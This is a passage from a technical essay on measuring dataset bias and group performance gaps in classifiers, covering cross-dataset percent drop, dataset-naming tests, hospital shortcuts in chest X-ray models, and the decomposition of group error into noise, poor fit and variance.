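That agreement is only limited evidence that the train–test gap tracks exposure. The empirical test was barely better than guessing at identifying who had been in the training data, with an AUC that exceeded 0.5 by 0.0013 on average and 0.0118 at most. Both versions of the ratio also have the same numerator. When the denominators are similar for the two groups, the rates of positive predictions determine the direction of both ratios, so the two versions agree whether or not the gap tracks exposure. The correlation between a group's train–test gap and the strength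 of the test's signal for that group, which was 0.83 across 72 observations, is more direct evidence.

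## Performance drops on new datasets as a measure of dataset bias

A classifier can have no train–test gap and still fail on data from elsewhere, because its training and test data come from the same source. The cross-dataset drop measures this failure, and some researchers still use it to judge image datasets. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024), for example, treats lower accuracy on a second dataset as "an indication of bias". But the size of the drop also depends on how hard the second dataset is, which can change the result completely.

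### Percent drop

Torralba and Efros used six image datasets that had some labelled objects in common: SUN09, LabelMe, PASCAL VOC 2007, ImageNet, Caltech-101 and MSRC. For each dataset, they trained one classifier to recognise images with cars and another to recognise images with people, using 500 images with the object and 2,000 without it. They tested every classifier on all six datasets, using 50 images with the object and 1,000 without it, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

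The score was average precision, which is computed from a ranking of the test images by the recogniser's output. For each image that contains the object, one calculates what share of the images from the top of the ranking down to that image contain the object. The score is the average of these shares. A perfect ranking gives 100% and a random one gives about 5% here.

Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of a recogniser that learned from collection $i$ when the test images come from collection $j$. The percent drop for collection $i$ is

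$$\text{percent drop}_i = \frac{s_{ii} - \text{mean}_{j \neq i}\, s_{ij}}{s_{ii}},$$

or (self − mean others) / self. The fall for cars from 53.4% to 27.5% is therefore a percent drop of 48%. The individual collections ranged from 7% for PASCAL to 73% for Caltech-101.

Torralba and Efros suggest four causes:

- **Selection bias.** A collection favours certain kinds of images, such as street scenes or whatever a keyword search returns.
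- **Capture bias.** Photographers tend to take pictures of the same thing in the same way. Almost all the mugs in a Google image search had their handles on the right.
- **Label bias.** People who label images draw the boundaries between categories differently, so one person's "grass" is another's "lawn".
- **Negative-set bias.** The images without the object may not represent the rest of the world. Nearly every photograph of a boat also shows water, so a recogniser that has seen few pictures of empty water may learn to detect the water.

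They tested the last of these directly. In a version of the task that required locating the car, they kept each collection's own cars but drew the images without cars from all six collections. Scores fell by 16 to 20% for SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL and by 6% for MSRC, but did not fall for ImageNet or Caltech-101. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* reports the opposite experiment, in which the test images without the object always came from the collection the recogniser was trained on. For a cow recogniser trained on the MSRCORID collection, this reduced the percent drop from 76% to 38.5%, so about half of the original drop was not due to how the cows looked. For the ETH80 collection, it made almost no difference.

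A drop could also be caused by the recognition algorithm. Torralba and Efros point out that people learn to see in quite narrow surroundings and cope well elsewhere, so a better algorithm might do the same. However, they argue that no reasonable algorithm could learn to call a family sedan a car from a dataset in which every car is a racing car seen from behind. That seems right for extreme cases, but in ordinary ones the drop measures the combined effect of the dataset and the algorithm.

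### Easy and hard test sets

The results for people are stranger than those for cars. The recogniser trained on ImageNet scored 20.7% on ImageNet and averaged 33.9% on the other five collections, a percent drop of −63%. Taken literally, this would mean that ImageNet has negative bias. In the table below, each row is a recogniser and each column is a test set.

| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC | Percent drop |
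|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 16.1 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 23.5 | 20% |
| LabelMe | 11.0 | 26.6 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 24.3 | 57% |
| PASCAL | 11.9 | 11.1 | 20.7 | 13.6 | 48.3 | 50.5 | −31% |
| ImageNet | 8.9 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 20.7 | 76.7 | 61.0 | −63% |
| Caltech-101 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 17.3 | 22.5 | 99.6 | 65.8 | 75% |
| MSRC | 9.4 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 93.4 | 78.4 | 62% |
| Mean of the other five | 9.8 | 12.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 46.7 | 45.0 | |

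The recogniser trained on ImageNet did worse on three of the other test sets than on its own, but far better on Caltech-101 and MSRC because those two are easier. Recognisers trained on other collections average about 46% on them but only 10 to 13% on the rest (bottom row). Without the two easy test sets, ImageNet's average on the other three would be 10.6% and its percent drop would be +49%.

Each row shows one recogniser's scores on different test sets, so a low score on another dataset can mean a weak training set or a hard test set. The scores in a column all come from the same test set, so a recogniser that scores low in most columns probably had a weak training set. A high average in the bottom row means that the test set is easy. On four of the five other test sets, LabelMe's recogniser comes last or second to last among the recognisers not trained on that dataset, so LabelMe's pictures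 of people do seem to be of little use for other datasets.

The two kinds of comparison fit together in a simple identity:

$$s_{ii} - s_{ij} = (s_{ii} - s_{jj}) + (s_{jj} - s_{ij}).$$

The first bracket compares two recognisers, each on the test set of the collection it was trained on. The second is the drop in performance on test set $j$ from training on $i$ instead of $j$. The table below gives both in percentage points, averaged over the other five collections.

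| Recogniser | Total drop | Difference in home scores | Cost of training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, people | −13.2 | −27.6 | 14.4 |
| ImageNet, cars | 23.0 | 4.9 | 18.1 |
| PASCAL, cars | 2.6 | −21.8 | 24.4 |

Using ImageNet's person recogniser on other datasets lowered scores on them by 14.4 points on average, but its percent drop doesn't show this because it also scored low on ImageNet. PASCAL's car recogniser has a percent drop of only 7% for the same reason, while ImageNet's has one of 40%. Yet ImageNet's car recogniser scored higher on all six test sets, including PASCAL's own (36.0% against 35.2%). Someone choosing between the two training sets by percent drop would pick PASCAL and get worse results on every test set.

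The last column, too, reflects more than the weakness of a training set. Its values are also high when collection $j$ is very narrow, because a home recogniser can exploit the peculiarities of its own collection. Torralba and Efros also measure how many home examples one example from another collection is worth, keeping the test set fixed. For cars in PASCAL's test images, one LabelMe example is worth 0.26 of a PASCAL example, so it takes about four LabelMe examples to match one from PASCAL.

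Outside test sets can also be easy in medicine. The network in *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology* had AUCs 5 to 11% higher on images from the World Health Organization than on images from the study that supplied its training data. The researchers concluded that human readers agreed with one another on a larger share of the outside images.

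Zhang and colleagues, who applied percent drop to chest X-rays, advise drawing no conclusion from a negative value. This is sensible, but differences in difficulty also affect positive values. A slightly easier test set could reduce a drop from 40% to 10%, and the lower figure would still look plausible.

### The sigmoid measure

*A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* criticises percent drop for a different reason, which is that dividing by the home score hides how good that score was. A fall from 100% to 25% and a fall from 25% to about 6% are both drops of 75%. The paper's cross-dataset measure uses the difference instead and passes it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1:

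$$CD = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{self} - \text{mean others})/100}}.$$

With scores in percentage points, ImageNet's two recognisers give

$$\text{cars: } \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.230}} \approx 0.557, \qquad \text{people: } \frac{1}{1+e^{0.132}} \approx 0.467.$$

According to the paper, the bias becomes more significant as CD rises from 0.5 towards 1. However, CD can only range from about 0.27 to 0.73, because scores lie between 0 and 100 and the difference between them, $d$, lies between −100 and 100 points. Over most of that range, CD is approximately $0.5 + d/400$. The value for cars, 0.557, is close to the neutral value of 0.5, even though it represents a loss of 23 points out of 57.

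CD can still rank collections differently from percent drop. With an older type of image feature, the cow recogniser trained on ETH80 had a percent drop of 92.6% and a CD of 0.57, while the one trained on MSRCORID had 82.0% and 0.61. ETH80's home score was only about 30%, so it had fewer points to lose. Whether that makes ETH80 less biased is debatable. CD doesn't record the home score either, since falls from 100% to 77% and from 33% to 10% have the same CD. It also doesn't correct for easy test sets, as the result for people shows. Reporting the two scores themselves would be more informative than either index.

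### Naming the dataset

Another test is to train a classifier to identify which of several collections an image came from, which does not require the collections to share a task. If the collections were random samples from one source, no classifier could do better than guessing on new images. With equal numbers of images from two collections, the best possible accuracy is $(1 + TV)/2$, where $TV$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of images.

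Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to identify which of 12 datasets an image came from. The best was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Some of that accuracy reflects the datasets' different purposes, so they repeated the test using only cropped images of cars from five of the datasets. Accuracy was 61%, against 20% for guessing. The cars differed between datasets. For example, Caltech-101 had mostly side views, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

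Larger collections have not made it harder for modern networks to tell which collection an image came from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He trained a network on a million images from each of three web-scale collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp). It correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, although they could browse the training images freely. As a control, Liu and He divided one collection at random into three. The network could memorise small training sets from this split but was right only about 33% of the time on new images, so the 84.7% reflects real differences between the collections.

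Researchers disagree about what those differences are. A network might recognise trivial traces of file storage, such as compression. Liu and He retrained the network separately on blurred, noisy and lower-resolution images. Accuracy was still 68.4% at 32 by 32 pixels, and they concluded that the network used more than low-level traces. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) tries to isolate the differences by keeping one kind of information at a time. For example, a depth map preserves a scene's geometry but discards its texture, so a classifier that can still name the source must be using geometry. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) disputes that naming accuracy is reliable evidence of differences in content. Its controlled experiments trace the signal to low-level cues about resolution.

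Even if that dispute were settled, naming accuracy would not show whether the differences affect any other task. A small stamp in the corner of every image in one collection would make that collection easy to name, but a pneumonia classifier might ignore the stamp. Zhang and colleagues showed how far the measures can diverge from performance. They trained two networks on two X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC, and tested them on a third, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). One network had ordinary training, while the other had adversarial training, which penalises a network when a second classifier can tell from its internal features which collection an image came from.

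| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on the home collections | 0.817 | 0.758 |
| AUC on the new collection | 0.740 | 0.705 |
| Percent drop | 9.42% | 6.99% |
| Accuracy of naming the collection | 99.37% | 77.58% |

The second network is better by both measures of bias, but it diagnoses less accurately than the first on the original dataset and on the new one. Its percent drop is smaller because, compared with the first network, it lost more performance on the original dataset than on the new one.

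It is also unclear how dataset bias relates to bias against people. Liu and He explicitly distinguish dataset bias from social bias, giving the example of a collection of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but extremely unrepresentative of the world.

### Hospital shortcuts

Differences between datasets are harmful when a classifier uses them as a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. The best-known case comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the X-ray study that Zhang and colleagues drew on. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table gives the AUC for detecting pneumonia.

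| Training data | NIH test set | Mount Sinai test set | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on data from both hospitals has an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals' test sets separately. The combined figure is higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH images. Most pairs of a positive and a negative case in the combined set therefore come from different hospitals, and a model can rank them correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues checked this by ranking patients by hospital alone, which gave an AUC of 0.861.

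A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

They then tested whether differences in prevalence cause the problem. They built training sets from the two hospitals with the same overall rate of pneumonia, 5%, but divided it differently. With equal rates at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined home test set and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 at home and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is much stronger evidence than an ordinary drop, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and kept the test hospital the same. (Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its figures are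 imprecise.)

Zech and colleagues say that a network could learn to use the tags that mark portable scans, or the chest tubes that treat a collapsed lung, but they did not measure whether theirs did. Accounts of this study often mention these two shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues write that the Mount Sinai model did rely on the tags, and that a model for the NIH images relied on chest tubes to diagnose a collapsed lung.

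Hospitals everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model that detects collapsed lungs by looking for tubes might do equally well at a new hospital and show no drop. It would still fail the patients who need it most, those who have not yet been treated. Zech and colleagues note that models that exploit common medical practice may generalise well but have little clinical use.

The size of the drop also depends on the performance measure. When the Mount Sinai model was tested on NIH data, with its threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases at each hospital, its precision fell from 48.2% to 1.4%. Most of that fall came from the lower prevalence of pneumonia at the NIH, which was 1.2%. Even with the same true and false positive rates as at Mount Sinai, precision there would have been about 2%. The AUC, which does not depend on prevalence in this way, fell from 0.802 to 0.717.

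*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with seven types of network and four public collections. It used only X-rays taken from one direction, so differences in view could not explain the results. Performance dropped substantially, and a separate classifier could identify the source collection almost perfectly. The paper emphasises drops in F1, which combines precision with the true positive rate, and in the area under the precision–recall curve. Both metrics depend on prevalence, so part of these drops may come from differences in how common the diseases were. Another part may come from the labels, which two radiologists often disputed.

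### Whether group gaps carry over to new sites

A classifier can use a patient's group as a shortcut, just as it can use the hospital. *Drop the shortcuts* reviews earlier findings that networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy. If the relation between group and disease differs between hospitals, a classifier that relies on that relation could treat two groups equally at one hospital but not at another.

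In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital, and tested them on that collection and on a pool of five others. The tasks were to detect three conditions and to recognise X-rays with no finding. For each task, they measured the gap between groups in the share of ill patients whom the classifier missed. On MIMIC-CXR, these gaps were as large as 30 percentage points between age groups.

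Networks with a high AUC in Boston also tended to have a high AUC elsewhere, but their group gaps elsewhere were much less predictable. The correlation between a network's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age. It was −0.50 for collapsed lung with patients grouped by sex and race, so networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

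These correlations are calculated across networks, so they show whether choosing a network with a small gap at the original site is a good way to get a small gap at a new one. For half the combinations, it was a poor way or worse. The correlations do not show whether gaps stay the same size, because a correlation could still be 1 if every gap doubled at the new site.

Yang and colleagues split the gap on a new dataset into the gap on the original dataset and the change in each group's performance, as in the worked example of the two hospitals. One network trained on CheXpert, from Stanford, wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate on the Stanford images, with a gap of −0.1 points. On the Boston images, the rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, and the gap was 3.2 points. An audit at Stanford would have missed this disadvantage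 for women because it appeared only on the Boston images.

The gap in Boston may reflect group bias in the network, or the women there may have been harder to diagnose. Yang and colleagues found that significant gaps remained for some tasks after they balanced the test set by age, race and disease prevalence, a precaution that *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) also takes. Other differences between the groups' cases could still contribute to these gaps.

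The study also compared ways to choose a network when only home data are available. Across 42 combinations of new collection, task and attribute, choosing the network whose internal features contained the least information about the patients' group led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest home gap. Among the training methods, adversarial training did best, here with a penalty for revealing the group instead of the collection. These results fit the idea that group shortcuts cause some of the gaps, but the evidence is indirect because a network can encode a patient's group without using it.

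### A causal claim about fairness and generalisation

A deepfake detector is a classifier that separates real images of faces from manipulated ones, and it often fails on kinds of manipulation absent from its training data. *Fair Deepfake Detectors Can Generalize* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that making a detector fairer causes it to work better on new datasets. If so, a performance gap between groups on the original dataset would be a sign that the detector will perform worse on new ones, and reducing the gap would also reduce that drop.

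The argument starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Fairness $F$ has an arrow to performance on new data $A$, which they measure by AUC. Two confounders affect both: the distribution of demographic groups in the data, $d$, and the capacity of the model, $m$. To remove their influence, Cheng and colleagues compare high and low fairness within each combination of $d$ and $m$, and then average the differences:

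$$\text{effect} = \sum_{d,m} \Big( E[A \mid F{=}1, d, m] - E[A \mid F{=}0, d, m] \Big)\, P(d, m).$$

This procedure, the back-door adjustment, gives the causal effect if the graph is correct. In the experiment, $d$ was one of six combinations of gender and race, and $m$ was one of two network designs. Low fairness meant ordinary training, and high fairness meant training that gave more weight to examples from under-represented groups. The estimated effect was 2.35 points of AUC, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.86 to 2.80.

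The estimate is reasonable evidence that reweighting helped these two networks. Attributing the improvement to fairness requires assuming that reweighting affects performance on new data only by making the detector fairer. But reweighting also makes a detector learn more from unusual faces, which could improve its performance directly and make it fairer as a side effect. The training method would then be a common cause of both improvements, which the graph does not allow for. The graph is also correct only if there are no confounders beyond the two it includes, and using two network designs controls for capacity only very coarsely.

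In Cheng and colleagues' own comparison on Celeb-DF, a collection of celebrity deepfakes, the fairness method FG had a lower disparity than the standard detector Xception (0.498 against 0.597 on their measure, where 0 is equal treatment) but also a lower AUC (68.3% against 70.9%). They attribute such trade-offs to uncontrolled confounders. A simpler reading is that the effect of fairness on performance depends on how one makes the detector fairer.

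Their full method, which adds further steps to the reweighting, improved both quantities on every new dataset for all four detectors they tried. But a detector's fairness on its home dataset was still not a good guide to its fairness on new ones. With the method, their best detector had a disparity of 0.119 on its home dataset and 1.460 on DFDC, one of the new datasets.

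## Noise, poor fit and variance as sources of a group gap

A classifier can do worse for one group than for another even when the dataset stays the same. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split this performance gap into three parts. The inputs may contain less information about one group's outcomes, the type of model may suit one group badly, or the training set may be too small to determine what the model should do for one group. The distinction matters because more training data will not help if the inputs contain too little information.

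### The decomposition

Which examples end up in a training set is partly luck, so Chen and colleagues average over all the training sets of a given size that a developer might have drawn. Each would have produced a slightly different classifier. For cases with particular inputs, call the label that most of those cases have the best answer, and the answer that most of the possible classifiers give the main answer. Then:

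- irreducible noise, $N$, is the share of these cases whose label differs from the best answer;
- poor fit, $F$, is 1 if the main answer differs from the best answer and 0 if it does not;
- variance, $V$, is the share of possible classifiers that depart from the main answer.

For squared loss, the usual choice when a model predicts a number, averages replace the majority votes and the expected error is simply $N + F + V$. The 0–1 loss takes more work. Let $p$ be the share of possible classifiers that miss the best answer. A classifier is wrong if it misses the best answer and the label matches that answer, or if it gives the best answer and the label doesn't match. With two classes,

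$$\text{error} = p(1-N) + (1-p)N = (1-2p)N + p.$$

If the main answer is the best one, then $F = 0$ and $p = V$. If it is not, then $F = 1$, and the classifiers that depart from the main answer are the ones that get the best answer, so $p = 1 - V$. Therefore

$$\text{error} = (1-2p)N + F \pm V,$$

with a plus sign where the main answer is the best one and a minus sign where it isn't.

Suppose that 20% of the patients with certain inputs have an unexpected label. If 10% of the possible classifiers miss the best answer, the expected error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 = 26%. If 70% miss it, the expected error is −0.4 × 0.2 + 1 − 0.3 = 62%. Variance lowers the error in the second calculation because the 30% of classifiers that disagree with the majority give the best answer. Noise also lowers it because an unexpected label sometimes makes a wrong answer correct.

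Averaging each term over a group's cases, with its sign and factor, gives the group's error. The group gap is then

$$\left|(N_A - N_B) + (F_A - F_B) + (V_A - V_B)\right|.$$

Chen and colleagues prove the same for false positive and false negative rates.

Even if inputs relate to labels in the same way for two groups, noise can differ between them because more of group B's cases lie where labels are hard to predict. Likewise, a straight-line model may fit the region where most of A's cases lie but miss a bend where most of B's lie. A group's variance depends on more than its own sample size. When two groups share one model, they also share the errors in its estimated parameters, but *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that these errors can still harm one group's predictions more than the other's, because the groups' inputs have different distributions.

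### What no model can remove

The best possible predictor has no poor fit and no variance, so its group gap is $|N_A - N_B|$. It follows (Chen and colleagues' Proposition 1) that if noise differs between the groups, a model can have an expected gap of zero only if it uses new information or has some poor fit or variance. For error rates, this is because no model can bring a group's error below that group's noise, so the two errors can only be equal at or above the higher noise level.

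Suppose the noise is 10% for group A and 14% for group B. A developer could close the gap by reversing a random 5% of the best predictor's answers for group A. This would raise A's error to 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 14% without reducing B's. Chen and colleagues consider randomising answers in this way ethically unjustifiable in clinical work.

Requiring equal error rates across groups can raise the average error far more when the decision-maker cannot tell the groups apart. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size and a signal about the true label. If the signal is wrong 5% of the time for everyone, following it gives both groups the same error rates. If it is instead always right for one group and wrong 10% of the time for the other, following it still gives an average error of 5%, but the only rules that give both groups the same true and false positive rates are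 those that ignore the signal. If the two labels are equally common, such a rule is wrong half the time.

A gap that comes from noise can still be unfair. The amount of noise depends on the inputs, and Chen and colleagues describe it as the effect of unmeasured variables. Choosing the inputs is part of building a classifier, so a developer who chooses inputs that work well only for group A puts group B at a disadvantage. Proposition 1 takes the choice of inputs as given.

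Credit scores show how noise can come to differ between groups. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked credit reports for 50 million US consumers to data on mortgages and demographics. A widely used score predicted default less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants, with an AUC 7% to 9% lower. Neither training a separate model for each group nor changing the groups' weights in training narrowed the difference much, so poor fit was not the main cause. About half of the difference came from what was in the credit files, such as fewer loans and shorter histories. People who had little access to credit in the past have thin files, which make it harder for them to get credit now. Even the best possible model of these files would pass on the effects of that earlier exclusion. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would reduce the disparity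 in approval rates by about half.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, similarly distinguish discrimination inherent in the data distribution (aleatoric) from discrimination caused by decisions during model development (epistemic). On standard tabular datasets, existing fairness methods removed epistemic discrimination effectively, but they handled aleatoric discrimination much less well when the data had missing values. "Inherent" is slightly misleading, since missing values often result from someone's decision about what to record.

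### Learning curves for each group

Variance usually shrinks as the training set grows, and noise does not. Chen and colleagues use this to separate them. They train a model on larger and larger samples and fit a curve to each group's error:

$$\text{error} = \alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples from the group, $\alpha$ sets the size of the part that shrinks, $\beta$ sets how fast it shrinks, and $\delta$ is the floor that the error approaches as $n$ grows. According to *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), most earlier studies of learning curves found a $\beta$ of 0.5 or 1.

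If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ for both groups, and the larger group has a floor of 10% and 10,000 examples, its error is 0.01 + 0.10 = 11%. The table shows the smaller group's error, and the gap between the groups, for two possible values of the smaller group's floor.

| Examples from the smaller group | Error with a 10% floor | Gap | Error with a 14% floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15% | 4 points | 19% | 8 points |
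| 1,600 | 12.5% | 1.5 points | 16.5% | 5.5 points |
| 10,000 | 11% | 0 points | 15% | 4 points |
| Unlimited, for both groups | 10% | 0 points | 14% | 4 points |

Collecting more examples from the smaller group removes the gap if the floors are equal, but if they are unequal, 4 points remain however much data both groups have. The gap can also be zero even when the floors differ by 4 points. If the group with the 14% floor had 10,000 examples and the other group had 400, both would have an error of 15%.

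A group's error floor, the error that would remain with unlimited training data, includes both noise and poor fit, so unequal floors do not prove that the groups have unequal noise. Trying a more flexible model is a partial check. If the floor drops, at least some of it was due to poor fit.

The formula also ignores what a shared model learns about one group from another. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore add a term for the total number of examples $n$ from all groups to the term for the group's own number $n_g$. With $a_g$ and $c_g$ for the sizes of the two terms, and $b_g$ and $d_g$ for how fast they shrink, the curve is

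$$\text{error of group } g = \delta_g + \frac{a_g}{n_g^{\,b_g}} + \frac{c_g}{n^{\,d_g}}.$$

They tested whether such curves can help plan data collection. From a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, they predicted the best way to divide a larger training set between the genres. On average, models trained on the predicted split had a lower error for the worse-served genre than models trained on an equal split or on the genres' natural proportions.

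Some learning curves do not have the assumed shape. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, compiled curves for 28 learning methods on 265 tabular datasets. About 14% of the curves had a significant stretch where more data increased the error or where the usual diminishing returns did not hold. The share was 27.9% for a simple type of neural network, but lower for the two methods that Chen and colleagues mainly used: 3.0% for random forests (which combine many decision trees) and 5.3% for logistic regression.

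### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues applied these tools to three datasets. The first, Adult, has 32,561 US census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a random forest on 80% of the records, without gender as an input. The error rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for men than for women (95% confidence interval ±6.9 points). The false negative rate was 44.8% for women and 38.8% for men, while the false positive rate was 3.3% for women and 11.1% for men.

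The gap in false negative rates shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives gaps of about 4 points for false negatives and 8 for false positives. The false positive gap was already about 8 points in the model trained on 80% of the records, so more records of the same kind would probably not reduce it. To see which new inputs might help, the researchers looked for subgroups with unusually large gaps. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the classifier missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men. The researchers suggest that the recorded variables explain managers' pay better for men, and that dividing managerial jobs into finer categories could help.

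The second task was to predict deaths in hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston. A logistic regression using the frequencies of 10,000 words in notes from the first 48 hours had an AUC of 0.81. Errors differed significantly among five self-reported ethnic groups. White patients made up about 71% of the data but did not have the lowest error, so group size alone cannot explain the ranking. Hispanic and Black patients had very different error rates despite similar death rates (10.3% and 10.9%). With more training data, errors fell for every group and seemed to level off, but only some of the differences between groups narrowed.

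The researchers then sorted the notes by topic. For notes about cancer, error rates ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for patients in the "Other" category. More training data did not reliably reduce these errors, so the researchers recommend adding inputs such as laboratory results and fuller medical histories. That is a reasonable inference from flat learning curves, but they did not test it. Some groups were also small, with only 832 Hispanic patients across all topics.

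The third task was to predict star ratings from the text of 13,244 Goodreads reviews, 82% of them about books by men. A random forest had a mean squared error of 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. The fitted floors were 0.0011 and 0.0013, so Chen and colleagues infer that noise contributes little to the gap. But floors this low are hard to believe. They imply that, with enough data, a model could predict ratings almost perfectly from the text, even though two readers can write similar reviews and give different numbers of stars.

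A second experiment with the reviews is more convincing because it varied the suspected cause. This time the researchers used linear regression. They kept 1,939 training reviews of men's books and increased the number for women's books from a tenth of that to the same number. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's, so collecting more reviews of women's books could close this gap. The reversal also suggests that women's books were the easier group to predict, which the overall gap had hidden.

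### Why noise is hard to measure

Measuring noise directly requires many cases with identical inputs, so that one can count how often their labels disagree. The income data has 105 inputs, and few people match on all of them, so an estimate has to use information from similar people. Chen and colleagues point out that no method is guaranteed to converge on the right answer without assumptions about the distribution. Their own estimates of the noise in the income data illustrate this difficulty.

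| Method | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | at most 29% | at most 13% |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.1% to 4.0% | 0.1% to 2.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 10% to 19% | 4% to 7% |

The upper limits are higher for men in every row, which supports the idea that men's incomes are harder to predict from these inputs. But the second and third rows contradict each other, since noise for men cannot be both below 4% and above 10%. Rolf and colleagues fitted learning curves to the same task and got floors of 16% for men and practically zero for women. The zero is an artefact of the fitted curve. The exponent for the women's own-group term was 0.018, so halving that term would take about $5 \times 10^{16}$ times as many women. In practice, the term therefore acts as a floor. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading the parameters literally.

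A newer approach uses soft labels, which record a probability for each case. If eight of ten radiologists see pneumonia in an image, its soft label is 0.8 and it contributes 0.2 to the estimate of noise. Errors in the soft labels can badly distort this estimate. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) reports one such estimate of the lowest possible error that was higher than the test error of an existing image classifier.

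Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extend the approach to the highest achievable AUC, which would allow a similar analysis of the AUC gap. Their method tolerates soft labels that are systematically too high or too low, as long as the labels rank the cases correctly apart from some random error. The true optimum is unknown for real data, so they test an estimate indirectly, by adding a known amount of label noise and checking whether the estimate changes as theory predicts. For the error rate, the prediction follows from the formula above. If the estimated noise is 10% and a random 20% of the labels are flipped, the estimate should rise to 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.20 = 26%.

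Comparing two models avoids some of these difficulties because noise belongs to the data and, under squared loss, cancels when one subtracts one model's group gap from the other's. Suppose group B's squared error exceeds A's by 0.09 with a linear model and by 0.05 with a random forest, and retraining on resampled data shows that variance accounts for 0.01 of the first gap and 0.02 of the second. The remainders, 0.08 and 0.03, include the same difference in noise, so poor fit adds 0.05 more to the linear model's gap than to the forest's. How much poor fit adds to each gap remains unknown.

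Chen and colleagues say in general terms that the noise cancels when one model's error rate for a group is subtracted from another's, but under the 0–1 loss it cancels only in part. The noise term is $(1-2p)N$, where $N$ is the noise rate and $p$ is the share of cases in which the model misses the best answer. With 10% noise, the term is 10 points for a model that always gives the best answer and 6 points for one that misses it 20% of the time. The difference in error rates still shows which model is more accurate for the group, but it does not divide cleanly into poor fit and variance.

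### Equal noise in the inputs, unequal errors

Two groups can have different errors even with unlimited data and inputs that are equally unreliable for everyone. Khani and Liang (2020) prove this for linear regression in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*. Suppose a student's knowledge $z$ fully determines a final score, $y = z$, but a program must predict that score from only an exam mark, $x = z + u$, where $u$ is a random error with mean 0 and variance 1 for every student. In their numerical example, two-thirds of the population belong to a group whose knowledge has mean 1 and variance 0.5. The knowledge of the remaining third has mean 4 and variance 1.

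Across the whole population, knowledge has mean 2 and variance 8/3. The best-fitting line has the slope

$$\frac{8/3}{8/3 + 1} = \frac{8}{11}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat y = \tfrac{8}{11}x + \tfrac{6}{11}.$$

The true slope is 1, but the fitted line is flatter because some of the variation in marks is luck. The flatter line pulls every prediction towards the overall mean, which raises predictions for the group with the low mean and lowers them for the group with the high mean. Including each student's group as an input corrects the average prediction for each group.

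| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| True average score | 1 | 4 |
| Average prediction without group membership | 1.27 | 3.45 |
| Squared error without group membership | 0.64 | 0.90 |
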